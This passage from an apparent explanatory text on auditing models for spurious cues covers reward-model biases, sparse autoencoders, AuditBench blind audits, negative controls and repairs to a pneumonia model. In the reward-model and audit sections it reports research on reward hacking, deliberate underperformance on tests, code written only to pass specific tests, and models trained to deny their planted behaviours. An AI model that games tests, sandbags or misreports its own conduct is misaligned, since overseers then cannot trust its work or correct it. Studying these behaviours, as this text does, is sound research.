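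Part of this gap comes from the sorting. Some templates may be confusing for reasons unrelated to subject area, and a model that fails on their exact wording will tend to fail on the synonyms too. The cross-domain group would then score lower even if the model had learned no link between templates and subjects. By the researchers' own criteria, a model that relies on templates should also do well in-domain on antonyms and random words, but OLMo 2 scored 46% and 15% on these, which looks more like reliance on particular words. Every in-domain score for GPT-4o mini on this task is a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests a handful of test cases.

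The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. They also report that templates from another subject area can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the problem affects safety as well as accuracy.

### What a reward model learns from people's choices

Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Training adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers to the same question, where a person has chosen the better one. If it gives the two answers scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is

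$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The lead $r_1-r_2$ is therefore the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection that many reward models learn from. When only one of the two answers used a structured format such as a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that knew nothing else about the answers would fit these choices best by giving structured answers a bonus of

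$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

Some of those answers were presumably better for other reasons, and a list suits some questions. But a chatbot in training can get the bonus by turning every answer into a list, even when a list doesn't help. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

### Changing one property of an answer

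Long answers often contain more information, so a preference for long answers in ordinary data does not show that a reward model favours length itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made pairs that differed mainly in one property. They tested length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites an answer to add the property, for example by replacing plain words with jargon.
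2. The language model rewrites the result to take the property out again.
3. The reward model scores the two rewritten answers.
4. Three people say which answer they prefer, and the majority decides.

Rewriting has side effects, such as smoothing clumsy sentences, so comparing the first rewrite with the original would mix these effects with the effect of jargon. The second rewrite is meant to avoid this by allowing a comparison between two rewritten answers, which should both have the side effects.

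The researchers then calculated the skew, which is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with the added property, and the miscalibration rate, which is the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. They used 100 questions for each property. They tested four reward models and, acting as judges, three general language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

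The models preferred structured answers in 89.5% of pairs and longer ones in 60.1%, but these rates alone don't show which bias is worse. People preferred the structured answers about as often, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The reward models chose flattering answers no more often than people did, while the language-model judges chose them in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

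The average miscalibration rate of 39.4% also needs careful interpretation. If a model and a group of people each choose the flattering answer half the time, but their choices are unrelated, they will disagree on half the pairs even though neither favours flattery more. Something like this may have happened with the reward models, which disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs without favouring sycophancy more than people did. The miscalibration rate measures how often the model's choice differs from people's, so the comparison of skews is better evidence of a bias towards a particular property.

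The researchers retrained the reward models on pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted property. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured these two properties more than people did, so retraining made them favour the properties less than people did.

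*DynaCF* (2026) runs a similar test in reverse. It removes surface features such as formatting and wordiness from the preferred answer, keeps the content, and records how much the answer's lead over the other answer changes and whether the preference flips. For example, if an answer leads by 1.2 points with its formatting and trails by 0.3 without it, the lead has changed by 1.5 points and the preference has flipped. When no valid rewrite is available, the method sets the sensitivity to zero. Reviewers who use the method should record such pairs as untested, because a zero would look like a pass.

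Paired tests have found other biases. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) changed only a short piece of text identifying a demographic group and found biased scores in every model architecture it tried. This suggests that the models learned the bias from the data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers a bias towards answers with many paragraphs, which a reviewer can measure by counting paragraph breaks. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. The reward models also favoured the writing styles of particular language models and were sensitive to the order of answers.

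### Searching for biases nobody has listed

A paired test requires someone to name the property first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose properties. Given two answers and which one scored higher, the model describes specific behaviours that might explain the difference. Both answers are then rewritten to add each behaviour to the lower-scoring one and remove it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer the kind of explanation that passed.

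The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed in both directions for three reward models. The ranges cover three versions of the trained explainer.

| Source of explanations | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of properties | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o, without further training | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Trained explainer | 44.4–48.4 | 38.0–41.4 | 42.9–45.3 |

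Training on the test results helped, and even an explainer with 4 billion parameters did better than GPT-4o, which had supplied its first examples. But more than half of its explanations still failed, so each one needs its own test. An explanation that passes doesn't necessarily reveal a bias, because a good reward model should give a higher score to an answer that gets more facts right. He and colleagues therefore select the behaviours that seem unrelated to quality, a judgement that requires knowledge of the subject and can't be determined from the scores.

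The same ambiguity arises when software directly searches people's choices between answers. Ravuru and Srivastava ran such a search on one set of safety questions and found that an apologetic refusal raised an answer's odds of being preferred 161-fold, but refusing may well be the right response to those questions.

*BiasScope* (2026) searches for unknown biases in language models that act as judges. A second model studies the judge's wrong decisions and its explanations for them. The judge must then explain its mistaken reasoning further, which tends to produce more errors. The second model lists the biases these might reflect and merges duplicates.

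### Naming the features inside a model

Everything so far requires only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also look for cues there. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list $x$ as a sum of features drawn from a large dictionary:

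$$x = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is for this token. The constant $b$ is the same for every token, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features don't reproduce. Training keeps $\varepsilon$ small and nearly all the $f_i$ at zero. A person names each feature from the examples that activate it most, as with the transcoder's features for vision models.

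In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to trace how a small language model, Pythia-70M, reaches its outputs. They used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each feature were set to zero, because testing every feature separately would take too long. The features with large effects, and the connections between them, form a feature circuit. When the model had to choose between singular and plural verbs, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of its performance, whereas it took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half.

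They then tried to repair a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and there were no exceptions to test the classifier on.

The circuit for this classifier had 67 features. The researchers read the texts that activated each one and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They disabled those 55 and, in one version, then trained the classifier a little more on the original data. The table shows percentage accuracy on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, where 50% would mean it no longer used gender.

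| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features disabled | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features disabled, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training examples included no male nurses. As Marks and colleagues argue, the procedure does not require a person to know the misleading cue in advance. But they had built the dataset around gender themselves, so they already knew which cue to look for when they read the features. The language model also has only 70 million parameters, and its autoencoders left 1–15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so a cue in that remainder would have no feature to disable.

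Two years later, *BiasReducer* (2026) applied a related idea to reward models. It uses an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder to find which attributes, such as length or a confident tone, affect the scores, and then edits only the reward model's last layer. Averaged across five reward models, results on three benchmarks rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points.

### Features on unfamiliar data

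People name a feature based on the texts they looked at, and it may respond to something else in other texts. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a feature for refusing requests, found in text formatted as a chat, did not transfer to ordinary web text. They warn that a feature linking gender and profession might likewise work differently in texts where the two are no longer correlated. The balanced test of the profession classifier is reassuring, but only for one pair of professions and one small model.

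Methods for finding concepts in a model's activations can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose the training texts contain concept A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. In a toy experiment of this kind, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders failed to recover A and C when they appeared together, even when training included the correct answers. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations, also failed when there were more concepts than dimensions to represent them. A slower method that works out the active features separately for each input succeeded. The failures are worrying for anyone checking for spurious relationships, because unusual combinations, such as a man who is a nurse, are the cases that reveal them.

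The dictionary may be incomplete even on familiar data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three types reproduced the activations well but found almost none of the features, and one of these found 3. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Rare cues are therefore the most likely to be missing from the list a reviewer reads.

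Autoencoder features lose some of the information in the original activations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using the original activations recognised objects in a set of photographs almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.998), while the best combinations of autoencoder features reached 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier used more label information.

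*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined whether sparse autoencoders help in practice when data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. The autoencoders' features at first seemed useful for identifying spurious correlations, but simple methods without an autoencoder achieved similar results.

However, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers using autoencoder features did better on unfamiliar images than classifiers using the original activations, except with one network, a ResNet, where they did worse. The features are perhaps best treated like heatmaps, as a source of guesses for the reviewer to test on the kind of text the model will receive in use.

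### Blind audits of planted behaviours

The strictest way to test these tools is to give them to auditors who don't know what is wrong with a model. In a 2025 study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 audit, teams that could only query the models failed to identify which ones deliberately underperformed on tests.

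People cannot repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and deference to users who are wrong. Most of these are not spurious relationships, but finding them also means looking for a pattern that nobody has named. Some copies learned their behaviour from conversations that displayed it and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit to its behaviour, which made 56 models in all.

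The auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each audit. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the auditor | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Plus many prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
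| Plus many prompts with the first words of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Plus changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used another language model to write a wide range of prompts. Without that help they did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the auditor seldom used them well. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall. They helped with one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, raising the auditor's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but two of the prompting tools reached 15.

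Auditors often missed a problem even when they had evidence of it. One model secretly wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder had features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a clue to this behaviour, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and missed it.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it. In the hardest group, the auditor did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with ordinary conversation. Nobody knows which group real flaws resemble. The researchers suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find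 than ones that emerge gradually during training, but a more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might find more of them.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A reviewer can ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply is often plausible, but it is also generated text, and ordinary training does not check it against the calculation that produced the answer. If people or a reward model give higher scores to explanations that sound sensible, training can make explanations sound more sensible without making them more accurate.

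*AuditBench* shows that a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. The models often admitted their planted behaviours when asked, but after the training against confession they rarely did, although they still displayed the behaviours. Changing their activations to make them more honest often led them to confess to faults they did not have. The auditor then spent its time on false leads, which helps explain the 22.3% in the table. Researchers can therefore change what a model reports about its behaviour while leaving the behaviour in place. Because these models had been trained or altered to give misleading accounts, the results do not show how often an ordinary model's explanations are wrong.

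Observing the models worked better than questioning them. The auditor reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery, through conversation alone, even when direct questions did not reveal them.

A stated reason can still suggest what to test. Suppose a language model judges 100 pairs of answers, and its explanations always give greater accuracy as the reason for its choice. A reviewer then pads the losing answers without adding information, and the model's choice changes in 40 pairs. If the original explanations mention length in only 4 of those 40 pairs, the other 36 left out a factor that was enough to change the choice.

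## Judging a surprising relationship and repairing the model

A test can establish that a model depends on a cue without showing that the dependence is a mistake. The cue may reflect a coding error, the way hospitals treat people or the disease itself, and each of these calls for a different response. A reviewer can tell them apart by asking five questions, starting with those that take the least work:

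1. Does the relationship reappear when developers train the model on other samples?
2. Could it come from the way somebody recorded the data?
3. Does it hold among people who received the same treatment?
4. Does the input also predict an outcome that it cannot affect?
5. Is there evidence from a trial?

### Chance and coding errors

Developers can check whether a learned relationship is stable by retraining the model on random resamples of the patients, as Caruana and colleagues did 100 times for the pneumonia curves. They drew wide error bars because resampling is known to understate the uncertainty of complex models.

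Resampling is weakest when the outcome is rare. Hackstein and Bender consider an irrelevant feature that half of all people have. The probability that all $n$ positive cases in a dataset happen to share the same value of this feature is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^n = 2^{1-n}$$

With ten deaths, that chance is about 0.2% per feature, so among 1,000 such features, about two will match all ten deaths by luck. Resampling cannot expose the coincidence, because every resample draws on the same ten deaths. Checking the survivors can, since about half of them will also share the feature. If the feature is rare among survivors, as the copyright tag was among photographs without horses, this check helps less and the reviewer needs new cases.

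Coding errors are easiest to spot when they produce impossible values. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, examined an additive model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, trained on the records of 26,564 children. Its curve for body temperature started at 10°F (−12°C). Possible errors in blood pressure were harder to recognise. The model's predicted risk fell at very low pressures, which made no medical sense. Only 19 of a sample of 5,000 children had readings more than 20 points below normal for their age, and a physician thought most of these were errors. A reviewer can check a few of these patients' original charts, or retrain the model without the suspect records and see whether the curve changes.

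### Patients who received the same care

In the invented asthma records, splitting patients by treatment showed that asthma doubles the risk at each level of care. This worked because only asthma and chance determined who got intensive care, so within each level, patients with and without asthma were alike in every other respect.

Now suppose that 20% of patients have severe pneumonia, but the records do not show which ones. Without asthma or intensive care, 30% of severe cases and 5% of mild ones die, or 10% overall. Asthma doubles each of these risks, and intensive care cuts them to a quarter, as before. Hospitals still give intensive care to 10% of patients without asthma, but they now choose only severe cases. They give it to 90% of asthmatics, including all the severe ones.

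| Who gets intensive care | Death rate in intensive care: asthma / no asthma | Death rate outside it: asthma / no asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Depends only on asthma and chance | 5% / 2.5% | 20% / 10% |
| Also depends on severity | 5.3% / 7.5% | 10% / 7.8% |

In the second row, asthma seems to lower the risk of death in intensive care by about 30%, although it doubles the risk for every kind of patient. The patients without asthma were in intensive care because they were severely ill, while most of the asthmatics had mild pneumonia. Outside intensive care, asthma still appears harmful, but much less than it really is.

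If the records included severity, the reviewer could solve the problem by comparing patients with the same severity and the same care. Without it, the reviewer can treat a reversal between the overall figures and those within each level of care as a sign that treatment is involved, but cannot rely on the size or even the direction of the effect within each level.

### An outcome that the input cannot affect

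Epidemiologists use negative controls to detect this kind of hidden difference between groups. Suppose a model learns that people who had a flu vaccine are 40% less likely to die over the winter. The vaccine may protect them, or frail people may be less likely to get vaccinated. To tell which, the reviewer repeats the analysis for deaths after vaccination but before flu starts to circulate. The vaccine cannot prevent flu deaths when there is no flu, but frailty affects the risk of death in both periods. If vaccinated people are already 35% less likely to die in the earlier period, most of the apparent benefit probably comes from something else.

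According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a valid control outcome must meet two conditions. The input must not affect it, directly or indirectly, and it must share the suspected sources of bias with the outcome of interest. Reviewers can also keep the outcome and replace the input with one that cannot affect it. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result. (Economists and political scientists use a similar check called a placebo test, as *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes.)

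*Are there non-linear relationships between alcohol consumption and long-term health?*, a review of observational studies, treats a causal relationship as likely if the main association is stronger than the one with the control. That standard seems too lenient for the vaccine example, where the difference between 40% and 35% would support only a small benefit. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, warns that the control can mislead by showing an association caused by a bias that does not affect the main result, or by showing none because two biases cancel out.

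The asthma rule is a poor fit for this method. Pressure sores, an obvious candidate for a control outcome, fail the first condition if asthma gets patients into intensive care. Asthma does not itself cause sores, but good nursing prevents them, so asthma would affect them indirectly. Fewer sores among asthmatics would still be useful evidence that they received better care, though sores would not strictly be a negative control.

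With many controls, a reviewer can estimate how large the bias in a dataset usually is. Bots and colleagues describe an approach by Schuemie and colleagues, who used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another. If the controls' estimated effects have a mean of $\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$, the reviewer can judge a new estimate $\hat\beta$ with standard error $s$ by

$$z = \frac{\hat\beta - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

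For example, suppose an input appears to cut the odds of death by 20%, a change of −0.22 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.08. The estimate is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which would normally count as strong evidence. But if the controls, which should average zero, instead average −0.10 with a spread of 0.10, $z$ is only about −0.9. The method assumes that the biases follow a normal distribution and that the new estimate is biased in much the same way as the controls.

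### Trials and unsettled cases

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because chance alone decides who gets a treatment. However, researchers can't randomly assign asthma or old age as they can a drug. They could test the doctors' explanation of the asthma rule by randomly assigning asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care or an ordinary ward. But Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise care just to get better data, so reviewers have to judge many surprises without a trial.

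Some surprises turn out to make sense. In the sepsis model, risk was lowest for children who took about five breaths a minute fewer than the normal rate for their age, whereas one would expect it to be lowest at the normal rate. Wang and colleagues explain that the official normal range for adults is 12 to 20 breaths a minute, but that healthy adults take only 12 to 15. On this account, the model had learned a more realistic normal rate than the official one, and the researchers left this part of the curve alone. (Their argument is about adults and the patients were children, so it is plausible but not proven.)

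Other surprising relationships remain unresolved. The pneumonia model predicts about the same risk for patients over 100 as for patients 30 years younger. This may be noise, because few patients were that old, or people who live that long may have genes that help them recover. Wang and colleagues say it would take further causal experiments and analysis to find out. The physicians didn't want to deny care to very old people on such weak evidence, so the team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients.

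This is a sensible way to treat an unresolved relationship, because the two possible errors have different consequences. If the model overestimates a centenarian's risk, the patient may spend an unnecessary night in hospital, but if it underestimates the risk, the hospital could send home someone who needs care.

### What each repair does to the asthma error

Suppose the reviewer concludes that the model should not use the asthma relationship to decide who can go home. The correct predictions are then the patients' risks without intensive care. In the original invented example, without the severity differences, these are 20% for asthmatics and 10% for other patients. The table compares several repairs, assuming that 10% of patients are asthmatic and considering only asthma and inhaler prescriptions as inputs.

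| Repair | Predicted risk, asthma | Predicted risk, no asthma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 9.25% |
| Delete the asthma input | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Delete it but keep inhaler prescriptions | 7.5% with inhaler, 9.2% without | 7.5% with inhaler, 9.2% without |
| Forbid asthma to lower the risk | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Train without asthmatics | 9.25% | 9.25% |
| Reweight the data so both groups die equally often | 9.25% | 9.25% |
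| Relabel every asthmatic as having died | 100% | 9.25% |
| Set the asthma term by hand | 20% | 9.25% |
| Train only on patients who had no intensive care | 20% | 10% |

Deleting the input is the simplest repair. Asthmatics then get the average risk of all patients,

$$0.1 \times 6.5\% + 0.9 \times 9.25\% \approx 9.0\%$$

which is higher than before but still less than half of 20%. The model no longer treats asthma as protective, but it also ignores a real danger.

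If the model has other inputs that reveal asthma, retraining brings part of the error back. The third row assumes that 80% of asthmatics and 5% of other patients have an inhaler prescription, and that the prescription itself doesn't affect the risk. In the records, 7.5% of patients with a prescription die, so the retrained model predicts a 7.5% risk for most asthmatics. With an additive model, a developer can avoid this by setting the asthma term to zero without retraining, which leaves the inhaler term unchanged. But if the two inputs shared the effect, as correlated inputs often do, the inhaler term already contains some of the error.

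A monotonic constraint forces a prediction to move in only one direction as an input increases. Here it would prevent asthma from lowering the predicted risk. The model that best fits the records under this constraint predicts a 9.0% risk for everyone, the same as deletion. If the developers apply the constraint during training, the inhaler term can take over part of the effect here too. A constraint can therefore prevent an effect with the wrong sign, but it cannot determine the correct size of the effect when the records contain no evidence of it.

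Rebalancing the data by adding more asthmatics doesn't help, because 6.5% of the new ones will have died too. To remove the association, the developers can count each asthmatic who died as about 1.5 patients, which gives both groups a death rate of 9.25%. Unlike deletion, this also stops the inhaler prescription from predicting survival, but the model still gives asthmatics less than half their correct risk.

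Changing the label worked well for the health-cost algorithm because the records contained a better measure of need. For the pneumonia network, Caruana and colleagues mention relabelling asthmatics as if they had died, to reflect the care they received, but note that this confuses care with death. A more consistent version would predict whether each patient either died or received intensive care. In the invented data, the rate of this combined outcome is 92% for asthmatics and 19% for the others. This would protect asthmatics, but the model would mostly predict what hospitals already do, including any unnecessary admissions.

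The last two repairs give asthmatics the correct risk, but both need information that the flawed model does not contain. To set the term by hand, someone has to know that the risk should be 20%. The term then has to raise the log-odds, compared with a patient without asthma, by

$$\ln\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.0925/0.9075} \approx 0.90$$

whereas the model had learned −0.38. Training only on patients who had no intensive care relies on the same-care comparison. If unrecorded severity affects who gets intensive care, as in the second version of the example, this repair gives 10% for asthmatics and 7.8% for others.

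### Editing curves by hand

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a free tool for editing the curves of an additive model on screen. A user can delete a term, drag part of a curve, flatten it, draw a straight line across a jump, or require that a stretch never fall. To meet that requirement, the tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest non-decreasing curve. If one step of a curve contributes 0.5 for 50 patients and the next contributes 0.3 for 150, the tool replaces both values with their average weighted by number of patients, 0.35.

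In the sepsis model, the team used this on the above-normal part of the breathing-rate curve, where the risk fluctuated. They rejected a straight line because it would have removed a plateau. Moderately fast breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis, so the plateau probably reflected a real pattern.

They also flattened a small dip in risk between 103°F and 104°F, because the lower scores might lead doctors to think that children in this range were healthier than they were. This edit has a strong case behind it, but it shows how an edit can change what a model predicts. The model was trained to predict whether a child was treated for sepsis, not whether the child had it. Doctors may wait to see whether a child in this range responds to fever medicine, and if they do, the dip correctly described what they did. The edited curve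 describes the physician's judgment of the danger, which the model's labels cannot confirm.

For the pneumonia model, the team set the asthma term to zero, which gave asthmatics average risk, and acknowledged that the true effect might be higher. They also smoothed the jump at age 86. Raising the risk for patients over 100 affected 28 patients, turned two correct predictions among them into false alarms, and reduced overall accuracy by 0.0004. GAM Changer also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. It recalculates accuracy for chosen groups after every edit, records each edit with a reason, and requires the user to confirm all edits before saving the model.

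These safeguards make edits visible but do not ensure that they are correct. In a trial of the tool, seven data scientists worked on a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. It gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five still raised the scores of applicants with almost no debt, one because they thought the model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another would not change the curve without asking a finance expert. A reviewer should therefore check whether each recorded reason concerns a factual error or a choice about how to treat people, because evidence can settle only the factual question.

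The trial measured the tool's usability, and the sepsis and pneumonia examples show what physicians chose to change. Neither the trial nor the examples show that patients fared better with the edited models.

### Repairing image networks with little data

An image network has no curve like the asthma one that developers can edit, so they usually have to retrain all or part of it. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five ways of doing this when data are scarce. Eight of their nine datasets had 1,000 images each and a misleading cue that was strongly linked to the label, such as background brightness, a watermark or the colours of a hospital's microscope slides. In these datasets, the rarest group, in which the cue pointed to the wrong answer, had only eight training images and two validation images, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. The ninth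 had 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size was a naturally occurring misleading cue for maturity.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 network on each dataset in the usual way and then applied each repair to it. They divided the test images into four groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and averaged accuracy across the groups. A network that uses only the cue gets 50% on this measure, however well it does on ordinary data. The table gives simple averages of the published results across the nine datasets.

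| Repair | What it does | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Retrains the whole network, with more weight on groups where it does badly | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the direction that represents the cue inside the network | 75.2% | 47.9% |
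| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for responding to that direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | Adds edited images that a teacher has labelled | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD, the method that Hackstein and Bender used, had the best average over groups on six of the nine datasets. In this study it added only the edited images that the teacher still assigned to the original class. From these images, the network can learn that the cue can change while the label stays the same.

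The comparison probably overstates CFKD's advantage. CFKD's teacher was another network, which the researchers had trained on data with equal numbers of images in every group. The other methods never had this balanced data. In practice, a human expert would have to label thousands of edited images. Both researchers have also co-written other papers on CFKD. DFR, meanwhile, was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend using images kept back from training, but here it mostly reused 32 training images, which the network already classified almost perfectly, leaving little to correct. On the follicle data, where it had 372 images, DFR came second, with 82.7% against 83.9% for CFKD.

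All the methods except CFKD need someone to record whether the cue is present in each image they use. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels by grouping heatmaps with spectral relevance analysis, the method that revealed the copyright tag. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and usually had to sort the groups by hand. In one dataset, the method grouped portraits by background colour instead of by gender, the cue under study. With labels obtained this way, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicle images, while the unrepaired network scored 72.5%.

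The other problem was choosing between versions of a repair. With only two validation images from the rarest group, a network that is right half the time on that group has a one in four chance of getting both right, so about five of 20 such versions will look perfect. In one dataset of portraits, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied at the first layer, but best on the test images when applied at the sixth. This problem most affected methods with many settings, especially RR-ClArC.

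Group DRO and P-ClArC raised average accuracy across groups on every dataset, even with the labels from heatmaps, although sometimes by less than one percentage point. No method worked well on every dataset. On one of the two sets of tissue slides, CFKD left the average unchanged at 75.4% and reduced accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not work out why, because they lacked the expertise to judge the edited slides.

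The study covers only one network design and yes-or-no image tasks, with a single known cue in each dataset. Its most useful lesson for a reviewer is to ask how many examples the developers had in which the cue was misleading, and how they identified them. If they had only ten such examples, a claim that the repair worked needs evidence from new data.

### Testing the repaired model

Repairing a model changes it, so earlier test results no longer apply. The reviewer first repeats the test that exposed the flaw, using cases that played no part in choosing the repair. For the asthma error, the reviewer switches asthma from "no" to "yes" and checks that the predicted risk no longer falls, or that it rises if the repair was meant to make it rise.

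The reviewer then checks whether the model has replaced asthma with a proxy, which may be the case if adding an inhaler prescription now lowers the predicted risk. Other patients' predictions also need checking, because a repair can change them too. P-ClArC, for example, alters the representation of every image, including those without the cue. A repair can also overcorrect, as when retraining made reward models rate well-structured answers lower than people do.

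The usual held-out score can get worse after a successful repair. In the invented records, changing the prediction for asthmatics from 6.5% to 20% raises their average squared error by

$$(0.20 - 0.065)^2 \approx 0.018$$

and the error over all patients by a tenth of that, about 0.002. The reviewer can calculate the expected increase before the repair and investigate if the actual one is much larger, or if the score also gets worse for patients without asthma.

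It is much harder to confirm that 20% is right. Of 1,000 patients in the invented records, 100 had asthma, and only ten of those received no intensive care. If two of the ten died, the 95% confidence interval for their risk runs from about 3% to 56%. Ten patients are too few to distinguish the repaired prediction from the original one, so the case for the repair rests on medical knowledge.

### Restricting or rejecting the model

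If no repair is convincing, the reviewer can restrict how people use the model. The narrowest restriction is to withhold predictions for patients with recorded asthma and let doctors decide as they do now. This leaves 10% of patients without a prediction and does not protect people with undiagnosed asthma.

Another option is to use the model only to prompt doctors to admit patients they would otherwise have sent home, and never to support sending home someone they wanted to admit. An asthmatic with a misleadingly low score would then get the same care as without the model. But the hospital would lose the savings it hoped to get by treating low-risk patients at home, which was the original purpose of the pneumonia project.

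The reviewer should reject the model if the known flaw is probably one of several and nobody can check for the others. The pneumonia team rejected its neural network for this reason, and the decision was easier because it could use logistic regression instead. If the only alternative is unaided human judgement, the reviewer also has to compare the model's likely errors with the errors people make without it.

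## How well human reviewers find the errors

Nearly every method described so far ends with a person looking at a curve, a heatmap or a list of examples and deciding whether something is wrong. Researchers have tested this last step much less than the methods themselves, and the experiment closest to a real review had only twelve participants.

### Twelve doctors and eight curves

For *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany to review part of an additive model. The model used data from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The researchers chose eight of its 68 plots: four curves for single inputs and four heat maps for pairs of inputs. Four of the eight agreed with medical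 knowledge and four contradicted it. The model had learned the contradictions from the records; nobody had planted them.

After a ten-minute video, each doctor read values off the plots and judged whether statements about them were true, such as that a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. They got 91% of the values and 83% of the statements right. Guessing would get half of the statements right, so someone who knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 83%. The doctors' median confidence was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. They understood the plots that contradicted medical knowledge about as well as the others.

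Each doctor also said whether to include each plot in the model, and here they hardly agreed at all. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

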